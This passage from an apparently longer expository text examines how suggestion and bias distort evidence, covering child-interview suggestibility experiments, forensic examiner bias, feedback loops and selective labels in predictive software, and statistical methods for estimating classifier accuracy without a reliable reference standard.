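The best known of these, *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995), describes a study of 176 children aged three to six. A man called Sam Stone visited their daycare classes for about two minutes. He said hello, praised the story the children were hearing, walked around the room and left. Before the visit, some of the children heard twelve stories about how clumsy he was. After it, interviewers questioned some of the children four times as if he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear, asking, for example,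 whether he dirtied the bear on purpose or by accident. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child what had happened.

| Three- and four-year-olds | Volunteered a false claim | Made one when asked about the book or bear | Said they had seen it | Insisted when gently challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral interviews, no stories | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stories only | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
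| Suggestive interviews only | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages for volunteered claims are percentages of children, and the others are percentages of answers. Five- and six-year-olds did better, but 30% of those who had both the stories and the suggestive interviews volunteered a false claim. The researchers assigned the 176 children to conditions by class, and there were only eight classes, so the exact figures are less certain than if each child had been assigned separately. The difference between 0% and 46% is probably too large for this to matter much.

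A false statement continues the cascade only if somebody believes it. Leichtman and Ceci showed 119 researchers and clinicians videos of three children who had heard both the stories and the suggestions. On average, the viewers found the child who made the most false claims the most believable, and the child whose account was entirely accurate the least believable. Their ratings of what had happened were no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.52. We can't tell from three hand-picked videos how well professionals judge children in general, but the results show that a false account can be detailed and confident enough to fool people who work in the field.

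In *More than suggestion*, Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998) tested interview techniques taken from transcripts of the McMartin preschool case, a 1980s California prosecution that ended without a conviction. They interviewed preschoolers about a man who had visited their class. When the interviewers used only suggestive questions, the children made 17% of the possible false accusations. When the interviewers also used the McMartin techniques, such as praising accusations and citing what other children had said, the children made 58%.

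These rates limit how strong the evidence from a disclosure can be. If 58% of non-victims would disclose abuse under some style of questioning, then even if every victim also did, the likelihood ratio of a disclosure would be only 1/0.58, or 1.7. That would raise the probability in the earlier example from 21% to 31%. At a false disclosure rate of 17%, the ratio could be as high as 5.9, and the probability could reach 61%. The real false disclosure rates for abuse are unknown and probably much lower than for a classroom visitor, but a child's statement is still weaker evidence if the interviewer would have got it from a child who wasn't abused.

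*Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), a follow-up with 120 children aged five to seven, tested two of the McMartin techniques separately. When the interviewer rewarded accusations, children made 35% of the false accusations they could have made, compared with 12% for children who weren't rewarded. Rewarded children were also more willing to confirm fantastic events, such as leaving school in a helicopter.

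All these interviewers were following a script. Real interviewers mostly mislead children without meaning to, and an experiment by Bruck, Ceci and Melnyk comes closer to that. O'Donohue and Cirlugea (2021), in *Controlling for Confirmation Bias in Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, summarize it from a 1999 conference paper. Each interviewer questioned four preschoolers about an activity with a visitor. The first three children had been to a birthday party with him, and the fourth had not. By then the interviewers expected to hear about a party, and they questioned the fourth child accordingly. Sixty percent of the children who had not been to the party said they had, and 85% of the interviewers concluded that all four children had been there.

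The interviewers had good reason for their expectation, since three children in a row had told them about a party. Investigators in a daycare case are in the same position after several accusations, even if the first accusations were true.

O'Donohue and Cirlugea describe other experiments in which the false belief came from somewhere else. In one, researchers gave a teacher and a social worker a list of things that preschoolers had supposedly done in a play session, half of which were false. The children agreed that about 30% of the false activities had happened, some of which involved touching. In another, parents read their children a story about a science demonstration the children had attended, with an invented ending in which a man wiped their faces with a cloth. More than half of the preschoolers later told an experimenter that the man had wiped their mouths. When the experimenter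 asked whether it had really happened or their mother had only read it to them, 71% maintained that it was real. A parent may therefore have distorted a child's account before a trained interviewer meets the child.

### How far the experiments apply to abuse

Lyon (1999), in *The New Wave in Children's Suggestibility Research*, accepts that researchers can produce false allegations but objects that this does not show how often interviewers do. Measuring that would require a representative sample of interviews. Bruck had based her view of typical interviews on transcripts that mostly came from defense lawyers, who had good reason to pick bad ones. In 1994, Ceci reported potentially suggestive methods in a third of the cases he had reviewed, but in 1995 he reported highly improper methods in the vast majority. Lyon points out that we cannot tell whether the interviews or the standards had changed.

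Lyon also argues that it is harder for a child to accuse someone of sexual abuse than of ripping a book, because the child may fear the abuser, love him or feel ashamed. In early experiments by the psychologist Gail Goodman, children aged four and older rejected nearly all suggestions of abusive behavior, such as that a man had hit them. But Goodman's interviewers did not question the children repeatedly or tell them that the man was bad.

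Other experiments show that children can be wrong even about painful events involving their own bodies. In one that Lyon describes, interviewers repeatedly asked preschoolers to think hard about whether various events had happened to them, including getting a hand caught in a mousetrap and going to the hospital. After ten weeks, 58% told a false story about at least one invented event. One objection is that getting caught in a mousetrap involves no loyalty or shame. Ceci and Bruck replied to such objections that real suggestive interviews are often more intense than anything researchers would do to a child, so the experiments may understate the danger.

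Lyon is right that the experiments do not establish a rate of false allegations, and it would be a mistake to distrust every child who answered a leading question. His point about typical interviews matters less when a recording shows what investigators said, as it did for the 34 children in the Michaels case.

### Better interviews

In *When Interviewing Children*, Saywitz, Lyon and Goodman (2017) describe something close to a consensus among psychologists on basic strategies for questioning children, though they think there is more than one good way to use them. Interviewers should mostly ask open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", because children answer these more accurately and in more detail than yes-or-no questions. Several organizations have turned this advice into structured protocols. The one with the most research behind it comes from the US National Institute of Child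 Health and Human Development.

A protocol helps only if interviewers follow it. O'Donohue and Cirlugea cite a study of Korean police officers who said they were asking open questions when they were not. They also cite a study of 43 Finnish interviews in which interviewers kept asking leading questions after the child had said a lot. They note that researchers know little about how often interviews under any protocol lead to false positives or false negatives.

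An interviewer can ask neutral questions and still be biased. In a survey of 784 American interviewers, 83% were concerned about false denials of abuse and 11% about false allegations. That may be a sensible priority if most of the children they see are victims, but an interviewer who worries only about false denials is likely to stop asking questions once a child has disclosed abuse.

O'Donohue and Cirlugea therefore want interviewers to test other explanations. If a parent may have planted an idea, the interviewer should ask the child to describe their conversations. A girl might say that she went to her mother because she wanted the abuse to stop, or that her teacher asked fifty times and looked disappointed until she said yes. These answers would have very different implications, and asking takes only a few minutes.

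Some of their other proposals are weaker. They suggest that evaluators publish how often they wrongly concluded that abuse had occurred, but evaluators don't know which of their conclusions were wrong. They also suggest that interviewers look for inconsistent or implausible details. Real victims contradict themselves too, so these details need the same testing as any other behavioral indicator.

They are unconvinced that interviewers should be kept ignorant of the allegation. An interviewer who doesn't know the allegation can't notice that the child has changed the story, and may still believe that most allegations are true. But they acknowledge research in which uninformed interviewers got more detailed and more accurate accounts. An interviewer could combine the two approaches by recording what the child says before reading the file, then asking about any discrepancies.

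### Bias among forensic examiners

Forensic laboratories have the same problem, although suggestion can't change a fingerprint. The cognitive psychologist Itiel Dror distinguishes two ways bias spreads. In a *bias cascade*, irrelevant information passes from one stage of an investigation to another, for example when the person who collects evidence at a crime scene also analyzes it. In a *bias snowball*, the bias grows as more examiners influence one another. For example, a detective tells a fingerprint examiner that the suspect has confessed, the examiner declares a match, and a handwriting expert who has heard about both also implicates the suspect. In court, the confession and the two expert opinions seem to corroborate each other.

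In 2006, Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework years before. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious FBI misidentification. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. This shows that experts can be swayed, but the sample was too small and the suggestion too extreme to show how often it happens. In 2008, Hall and Player tested 70 examiners with a milder manipulation, telling some that the print came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. They found no effect on the examiners' conclusions.

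O'Donohue and Cirlugea cite a survey of 403 examiners in 21 countries, most of whom believed that they were immune to bias or could overcome it by willpower.

The fiercest dispute followed a 2021 experiment in which Dror and colleagues gave 133 forensic pathologists the same medical findings about a dead child. Some read that the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and others read that the child was white and had been with a grandmother. The first group was more likely to call the death a homicide. Many pathologists objected that the caregiver's identity is relevant, because unrelated men kill young children more often than grandmothers do. They also objected that the experiment could not separate the effect of the caregiver from the effect of race.

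The critics have a point about relevance, but a court can still end up counting the same fact twice. This happens if the pathologist lets the caregiver's identity affect the ruling, and a prosecutor then presents as evidence both the ruling and the fact that the caregiver was the boyfriend. A pathologist could avoid this by recording what the medical findings show before reading about the family, then noting separately what the family history adds. Dror recommends a similar order of work for laboratories, called *linear sequential unmasking*.

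### The same structure in software

A program can start a cascade, just as a teacher can. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a general cycle in which developers train a model on past decisions and outcomes, its predictions influence new decisions, and those decisions produce the data for the next model. Dependence can enter at several points in this cycle.

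A classifier's suspicion first influences its own confirmation when a reviewer sees the score before judging the case. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. If a company reports that human reviewers confirmed most of its program's flags, they may therefore have agreed mostly because they had seen the flags.

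People don't always defer to software. A technical fault once gave staff in Allegheny County wrong risk scores for some families, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. These staff also had the caller's account and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only a flagged message and a score has much less evidence for recognizing a wrong score.

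Organizations often learn outcomes only for the people they acted on, or only for those they left alone, which computer scientists call the *selective labels* problem. Courts are the standard example. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. A released defendant can miss a court date or commit a crime, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

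Selective labels can make a poor classifier of a hidden state look excellent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pupils are suicidal. A program flags 500 pupils, and counselors interview all of them and identify the 80 who are suicidal. Counselors learn of 12 of the 120 suicidal pupils the program missed in some other way. The school's records then contain 92 suicidal pupils, 80 of whom the program flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 87% when it is actually 40% (80 of 200). Cerebral's evaluation of its crisis detector was open to the same error.

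The gap can be large. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The evaluators looked for sepsis in patients with and without alerts and found that the program had missed 67% of the patients who had it, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. They could find the missed cases in hospital records because sepsis usually becomes apparent eventually, whereas a pupil who hides suicidal thoughts may leave no record.

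### Closer watching and retraining

Anyone who watches one group more closely than another will find more cases there, even if the state is equally common in both. Suppose two schools have 2,000 pupils each, and 5% of the pupils at each are suicidal. Counselors interview 400 randomly chosen pupils at the first school and 100 at the second, and find 20 suicidal pupils at the first and 5 at the second. If the schools record everyone who wasn't interviewed as not suicidal, the recorded rates are 1% and 0.25%, and a model trained on these records will predict four times the risk at the first school.

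If the district divides the next 500 interviews in proportion to predicted risk, the split stays at 400 to 100 and the error persists. If it sends all the counselors to the school with the higher predicted risk, they will find about 25 suicidal pupils there and none at the other school, which will make the model look right. The district could avoid this by training only on pupils who had interviews, since the rate among them is 5% at both schools. That works here because the counselors chose pupils at random within each school, but it can fail when a model chooses them.

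Most of the evidence for such loops comes from simulations. Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the groups used drugs at similar rates. But in a randomized trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm's predictions and days when they followed an analyst's. The analysts may have relied on similarly skewed records, so the trial mostly shows that the algorithm did not increase racial disparity in arrests beyond what the analysts' predictions produced. Two of the three researchers had also helped found the company that sold the algorithm.

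Closer watching may also matter less in child welfare than critics assume. Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017) examined American reports of child maltreatment and concluded that families' contact with social services inflates the number of reports only slightly. This somewhat eases the concern about models trained on repeat reports, but it provides less evidence about how hard investigators look after a report when they have seen a high score.

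Retraining can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when acting on a flag prevents the outcome. Vaid and colleagues (2023) used data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems to simulate doctors acting on a model's predictions of death and saving some of the patients. The saved patients' data still looked like those of people who die, but the patients were now labeled as survivors. Retraining the model on these records reduced its specificity by between 9% and 39%. A suicide model could degrade in the same way if it led to effective help, whereas retraining it on counselors' confirmations could increase its confidence in its old mistakes.

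### Safeguards

The simplest protection is *blinded review*, in which a reviewer judges the case before seeing the score. The queue must also include cases the program did not flag, and the reviewer must not know which they are. Otherwise, a case's presence in the queue reveals that the program flagged it. A government test of behavior screening at American airports lacked this protection, because officers knew which passengers they had picked at random. After recording a first judgment, the reviewer can see the score and change the decision. The final decision may well be better, but only the first judgment is independent evidence about the program.

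Random audits of unflagged people address selective labels. In the example with 10,000 pupils, suppose counselors also interview 500 pupils chosen at random from the 9,500 the program did not flag, and find that six are suicidal. That suggests the program missed about 114 pupils in all and has a sensitivity of about 41%. With only six cases the estimate is rough, but its 95% confidence interval, about 24% to 66%, still excludes the 87% in the school's records.

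The audit requires as many interviews as the flags did, and it means asking pupils whom nobody suspects about suicide. Any mistakes the counselors make will also affect its results. The school could do fewer interviews by sampling more heavily among pupils who scored just below the cutoff, as long as it knows each pupil's chance of selection and corrects for it. It can't skip the low scorers altogether, because it would never find out about suicidal pupils to whom the program gives low scores.

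Both measures are of little use without a record of who knew what and when. The record should give the time of each judgment, who made it and what that person had already seen or heard, including scores, earlier opinions and conversations with colleagues. Interviewers should record the whole interview, because a summary such as "the child disclosed abuse" leaves out the questions and the child's own words, which a later reader most needs. Developers should keep the same information with every training label. They can then train or test a model only on labels from people who had not seen its output, and count three opinions that came from one worried phone call as one.

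## Estimating accuracy when the reference standard is itself wrong

A test can look accurate because its own result helped to decide who counted as a true case. Epidemiologists call this *incorporation bias*. Cheung, Ko and colleagues (2004) provide a clear example in *Correlation of colposcopic anogenital findings and overall assessment of child sexual abuse*. Doctors at a Hong Kong hospital used a colposcope, a magnifying instrument, to examine 77 girls referred for suspected sexual abuse. They sorted the findings into four categories, from normal to clear evidence of injury by force or penetration. An overall assessment, based partly on these findings, then rated the likelihood of abuse from no evidence to definite. Clear evidence of injury was present in 9 of the 16 definite cases (a sensitivity of 56%) and absent in 60 of the other 61 girls (a specificity of 98%), for a likelihood ratio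 of 34.

But the 98% mostly reflects a rule in the overall assessment, which included the findings. Under that rule, a clear injury with no history of an accident was enough by itself for "definite abuse", so a girl with such an injury could hardly count as a false positive unless someone explained it as an accident. The one such case was a four-year-old whose sister had hurt her with a toy wand in the bath.

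The paper describes the evidence in each definite case, so we can redo the calculation and avoid the circularity by requiring evidence other than the injury. The seven definite cases without clear injury rested on gonorrhea, syphilis or a confession. Among the nine with clear injury, the paper lists other evidence (gonorrhea) for only one. That leaves eight definite cases, and the examination detected one of them (12.5%). It also flagged 9 of the other 69 girls (13%), so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

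That figure is no more believable than 34. Many of the eight girls with an unexplained injury and nothing else on the list were probably victims, and the team may have had evidence not on the list. Such an injury is probably strong evidence of abuse, but this study can't show how strong.

Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that the two assessments are not independent. They argue that the overlap should have raised agreement between the assessments, yet agreement was still low. This is a good argument for their main conclusion, that a normal examination does not rule out abuse, but it doesn't justify the likelihood ratio of 34, which the overlap inflated. The rules also made the likelihood ratio for "concerning" findings, such as fresh cuts and bruises, too low. It was zero, as if these findings ruled out abuse, because the rules classed a girl with these findings and a convincing account of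 abuse as a "probable" case, not a definite one.

Of the 13 studies that Bailhache and colleagues reviewed, this was the only one in which they judged that the test was clearly not independent of the reference standard. They could not tell for seven others, including the study of the twelve-symptom interview. A program that reads clinical notes also lacks this independence if its developers score it against a diagnosis that the clinician based on those notes.

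### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Even an independent reference standard misleads if evaluators apply it mostly to flagged cases. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*, and it is how selective labels made a school's program look better than it was. A random audit of unflagged cases corrects the error, but if evaluators check some groups more heavily than others, they must count each checked case as many times as it takes to represent its group. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages:

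| Program's score | Messages | Read by staff | Crises found | Weight | Estimated crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Just below the cutoff | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Low | 95,000 | 1,900 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

Without the weights, the program seems to catch 400 of 427 crises, a sensitivity of 94%. With them, it catches 400 of about 600, or 67%. Weighting removes the bias, but large weights make the estimate unstable. Half of the estimated misses come from just two low-scoring messages. Sampling error in that one row means the low scorers could include about 12 to 360 crises, which puts the sensitivity between 46% and 78%.

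Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a real case at Meta, which wanted to know how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 out of more than a million accounts, from a queue in which flagged content was overrepresented. In the reviewed sample, 31.9% of accounts were scams. After weighting, the estimate was 3.0%. Meta was considering three cheaper substitutes for expert review, two of them language models. One had agreed closely with the experts on the unweighted sample, but after weighting, the three had sensitivities of only 17% to 32%, and Meta rejected them all. (The company altered the published figures for confidentiality but says that their relative sizes are right.)

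The order of corrections matters. Another popular method subtracts a program's average error in the labeled sample from its estimate for the whole population. This lowered one candidate's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted figure, because the method assumes the labeled sample is representative.

The 3.0% isn't ground truth either. When nobody has set the chance of review in advance, analysts have to estimate the weights from the accounts' recorded characteristics. This assumes that reviewed and unreviewed accounts with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be scams. The equivalent assumption would fail at a school if counselors interviewed the pupils who looked most unhappy but did not record how unhappy anyone looked.

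### From a flag rate to a prevalence

If we know a test's sensitivity and specificity, we can estimate how many people are in the target state without knowing who they are. Flags come from people in the state and from people who are not:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

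The numerator is the flag rate minus the false positive rate. If a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 20% of a school's pupils, the estimated prevalence is 0.15/0.75, which is also 20%, because the false positives happen to equal the false negatives. The correction works well here, and an error of one percentage point in the specificity hardly matters. It works badly when the flag rate is close to the false positive rate:

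| Flag rate | Specificity 94% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| 6% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 5% | −1.4% | 0% | 1.3% |

At a flag rate of 6%, the same one-point error in specificity determines whether the estimate for the school is zero or 26 suicidal pupils per thousand. Programs that detect rare states nearly always have this problem, because most of their flags are false. Few developers know their program's specificity to within a percentage point, and it can change when the program is used on a new group of people.

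A negative prevalence estimate means that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong. As Obradović (2022) points out in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, this is true whenever the flag rate is not between the false positive rate and the sensitivity. For example, if an agency substantiates only 15% of its abuse allegations, the median error rates estimated for professional evaluators (18% false positives, 36% false negatives) give a prevalence of −7%. Professionals with those error rates would substantiate 18% of allegations even if every one were false, so this agency's staff must have a lower false positive rate, but we can't calculate it from the formula.

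### Learning error rates from agreement

*Latent class models* are designed to estimate raters' error rates using only a record of who gave which label to which case. They assume that every case belongs to one of two hidden classes, such as suicidal and not suicidal, and that raters make mistakes independently within each class.

Suppose raters A, B and C label 1,000 messages. A and B agree on 740 of them, A and C on 660, and B and C on 620. To keep the algebra short, assume that each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of message. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

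agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

For A and B the left side is 0.48, for A and C it is 0.32, and for B and C it is 0.24. Therefore (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. The calculation doesn't require knowing which messages came from suicidal people. A agrees with B and with C more often than B and C agree with each other, and if mistakes are independent, that can only be because A makes fewer.

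The three raters would agree at the same rates if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so using the model requires assuming that raters do better than chance.

A real rater's sensitivity usually differs from their specificity. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and since the shares of the patterns add up to 100%, the data provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard procedure for larger groups of raters. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

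Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough if both are applied to two populations with different prevalences. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, if each test has the same accuracy in both populations. That assumption is doubtful for a school and a clinic, because non-victims at the clinic are more troubled and harder to tell from victims.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose A, B and C all learned to label a message as suicidal if it mentions death, and that this rule is right 70% of the time. A follows the rule in 90% of cases, B in 80% and C in 70%, and they depart from it at random. Their agreement rates are again 740, 660 and 620 in 1,000, so the model's accuracy estimates are again 90%, 80% and 70%. Their actual accuracies are 66%, 62% and 58%.

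The model measures how closely each rater follows the rule they share. Its results cannot distinguish the class "suicidal" from the class "mentions death", because either would produce the same answers from the raters. With four or more raters, a statistician can test whether the independence assumption fits, and may discover that two raters copy each other. But the test would miss a rule that all the raters share, because such a rule fits the model perfectly. A language model that learned the rule from human labels makes a poor extra rater for the same reason.

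Medical tests can share errors too. Obradović gives the example of two tests for streptococcus that both use throat swabs. If a nurse swabs badly, both tests miss the infection.

### Reporting a range

When the errors may be related in unknown ways, researchers can use *partial identification* to calculate every accuracy compatible with the data instead of a single figure. In Obradović's simplest example, the reference test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, half of its results are positive, and a new test agrees with 90% of its positives and 90% of its negatives. Most studies would report that the new test is 90% accurate.

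Among 1,000 people, the reference is wrong about 100, and the new test gives a different result from the reference for 100. These could be the same 100 people, in which case the new test is always right. Or the new test could repeat all 100 of the reference's mistakes and make 100 of its own, in which case it is 80% accurate. The true sensitivity and specificity can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Testing more people with the same two tests would not narrow this range.

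In this example, assuming that the errors are independent would produce a single answer, that the new test is perfect. When the tests have something in common, Obradović prefers the weaker assumption that the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake when the reference is wrong. If this holds for both sick and healthy people, the range shrinks to 80–90%, so the usual estimate of 90% becomes the best possible case.

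He applies the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the final results of the manufacturer's study, the test missed 15.4% of the infections found by PCR, a laboratory test. But PCR also misses some infections, often because there is no virus at the spot swabbed. Suppose that PCR finds 900 of 1,000 infected people and never gives a false positive. The antigen test then finds about 761 of those 900. It may also find some of the other 100, but no more than about 40, because so few people in the study tested positive on the antigen test alone. It would therefore miss between 20% and 23.9% of infections. American regulators had asked for a sensitivity of at least 80%, which the test appeared to meet easily but may not have met.

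The same reasoning applies to a classifier that developers have tested against substantiation decisions. If the decisions are wrong in a share r of cases and the classifier disagrees with them in a share d, the classifier's error rate is between |r − d| and r + d. If half of the allegations are true, the professionals' estimated error rates give an r of 27%. A classifier that agrees with the professionals 90% of the time is then between 63% and 83% accurate. One that agrees only 73% of the time could be between 46% and 100% accurate.

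These ranges still depend on the assumed errors of the reference standard, but an evaluator can enter a range for those too. If r is between 20% and 35%, the classifier with 90% agreement is between 55% and 90% accurate. That range is too wide to help much in choosing a product, but the agreement figure doesn't support a narrower one.

Medical researchers can often narrow the assumed range with autopsies, biopsies or patients' responses to treatment. Evaluators of abuse have little except cases with confessions or photographs, and professionals may make fewer mistakes in those than in ordinary cases.

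### Disagreement that is not error

All these methods assume that each case has a right answer. Sometimes it doesn't, as when clinicians disagree about whether thoughts of death count as suicidal thoughts. A message that could be a joke or a plan does have a right answer, because its writer either has a plan or doesn't.

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' output have studied this problem closely because they validate these "judges" against human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. Most evaluators still make raters pick one. Raters could instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, and the paper calls these answers a *response set*.

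Suppose 100 clinicians judge whether each of two messages expresses suicidal thoughts. For the first message, 60 accept only "yes" and 40 accept only "no". For the second, all 100 think either answer is reasonable, and 60 choose "yes" when forced to pick.

| What the evaluator keeps | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution of forced choices | 60% yes, 40% no | 60% yes, 40% no |
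| Response sets | 60% accept yes, 40% accept no | 100% accept yes, 100% accept no |

The majority vote hides disagreement among raters. The distribution of their answers shows it, but doesn't distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who are all unsure. Only the response sets show that a program answering "no" to the second message contradicts none of the raters.

The information lost by forcing clinicians to choose one answer matters most when they and the programs resolve doubt differently. Suppose that 70 of 100 messages are clear and that both answers are reasonable for the other 30. The clinicians answer "no" when in doubt, to avoid false alarms. The first program gets all 70 clear messages right but answers "yes" when in doubt, so it agrees with the clinicians on 70 messages. The second gets 14 clear messages wrong but answers "no" when in doubt, so it agrees with them on 86.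 An evaluator who relies on the forced choices would pick the second program, even though it is worse on the clear messages.

Guerdan and colleagues found that this happens with real systems. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges selected with the standard approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

The first version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how much can depend on a single unrecorded detail. It used a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The available data combined the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say", much as the suicide software described earlier merged "unsure" with "negative". Nobody knows how many of the raters behind that combined answer would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values. For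 each, they calculated how often a model would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment. Two of the five older models they tested did as follows:

| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

Claude is clearly better if the share is 20% and clearly worse if it is 30%. Mistral's scores are what we would expect from a model that called nearly everything toxic, which becomes the right policy once enough raters would accept that label. We can't tell from the ratings alone which column is correct.

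In simulations, the same researchers found that allowing a third answer, "maybe", largely solves the problem if the instructions say exactly when to use it. With that option, one rating per item was as good for choosing a judge as three without it. Raters' random mistakes harmed the choice of judge less than forced answers did, because every judge is scored against the same mistaken ratings. But those mistakes did distort estimates of how common toxic comments were.

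Some disagreement between raters should not be preserved. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute labeling errors to three sources: the difficulty of the item, lasting tendencies of the rater, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Asking people to label the same items again helps identify the effect of circumstances, because fatigue makes a rater's answers vary between sessions. A lasting difference between raters is harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, one rater knows that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures, and another consistently labels the claim false. Treating these answers as two valid perspectives would preserve a mistake. A majority vote would be worse if most raters lacked the medical knowledge.

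Chew and colleagues also extend their model to tasks in which each rater can have a different true answer, and offer a way to check whether one shared answer fits the ratings better. This could help an evaluator decide whether to combine the ratings of suicidal messages or keep them separate. But even unanimous ratings describe the message rather than the writer's state, so response sets are a good reference standard for a program that sorts messages and a poor one for a program meant to detect intent.

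Someone also has to decide how many clinicians must accept "yes" before the service responds, and that number should depend on how drastic the response is.

Each method replaces the assumption of a perfect reference standard with a different one:

| Method | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted audit of unflagged cases | Every case had a known chance of selection, and the checks are accurate | Missed cases stay hidden and sensitivity usually looks too high |
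| Weights estimated from recorded characteristics | Checked and unchecked cases with the same characteristics are alike | The bias remains, in an unknown direction |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity are known and apply to this population | Prevalence can be far off, or negative, when the state is rare |
| Latent class model | Raters' mistakes are independent within each class | Shared mistakes count as accuracy |
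| Hui and Walter's two-population method | Mistakes are independent, and each test is equally accurate in both populations | Differences in accuracy distort the estimated error rates and prevalences |
| Partial identification | The reference standard's error rates lie within a stated range | The reported range may not contain the true accuracy |
| Majority vote | There is one right answer and most raters find it | Informed minorities lose, and doubtful cases look certain |
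| Distribution of forced choices | People and programs resolve doubt in the same way | The evaluator may choose the worse program |
| Response sets | Raters mark all the answers they find reasonable, and only those | Overcautious raters accept everything, and almost no program can fail |

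## Testing whether a classifier measures the intended state

Raters who label a message as suicidal whenever it mentions death can look very accurate in a latent class model, because their agreement doesn't show what they are responding to. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence, anxiety and other characteristics that nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the state it is meant to measure. They proposed testing a measure without ground truth by working out what it should be related to if it works, and then checking whether it is.

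Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a procedure. A measure should agree with a different kind of measure of the same state (*convergent validity*), and it should agree less with measures of other states (*discriminant validity*). Suppose a program scores students' messages for suicidal thoughts and for anxiety, and an interviewer who has not read the messages asks the same students about both. Two hypothetical programs might produce these correlations:

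| Measures compared | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts according to the program and the interview | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Suicidal thoughts and anxiety, both according to the program | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Suicidal thoughts according to the program, anxiety according to the interview | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Program B's two scores are almost the same, and its score for suicidal thoughts predicts anxiety better than it predicts suicidal thoughts, so it probably measures how unhappy a message sounds. A developer who reported only the top row could still present either program as a success. Campbell and Fiske wanted more than one method because two scores from the same program tend to agree anyway, since both depend on text features such as length or swearing.

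### What a distress classifier may detect instead

The most obvious thing a classifier might detect instead of the intended state is topic. If developers take their positive examples from a forum about suicide and their negative ones from elsewhere, the classifier can separate them by topic alone. If it does, it will flag a pupil's essay on suicide in *Hamlet*. Fiction is even harder to classify, because a teenager writing a story whose narrator takes an overdose may write much the same sentences as a teenager who is planning an overdose.

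A program can also learn to detect traits of the writer instead of the intended state. Young people write "kms" more than older people do, so a program that relies on slang partly detects age. If most of the positive examples come from a crisis line in one city, the program may learn to detect the local dialect.

Some of these features help with prediction because the risk of many conditions varies with age. But a program that detects youth can't distinguish distressed pupils from the others in a class where everyone is 15. A counselor who believed that it detects distress would also misread its scores.

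### Comparing the intended outcome with an unintended one

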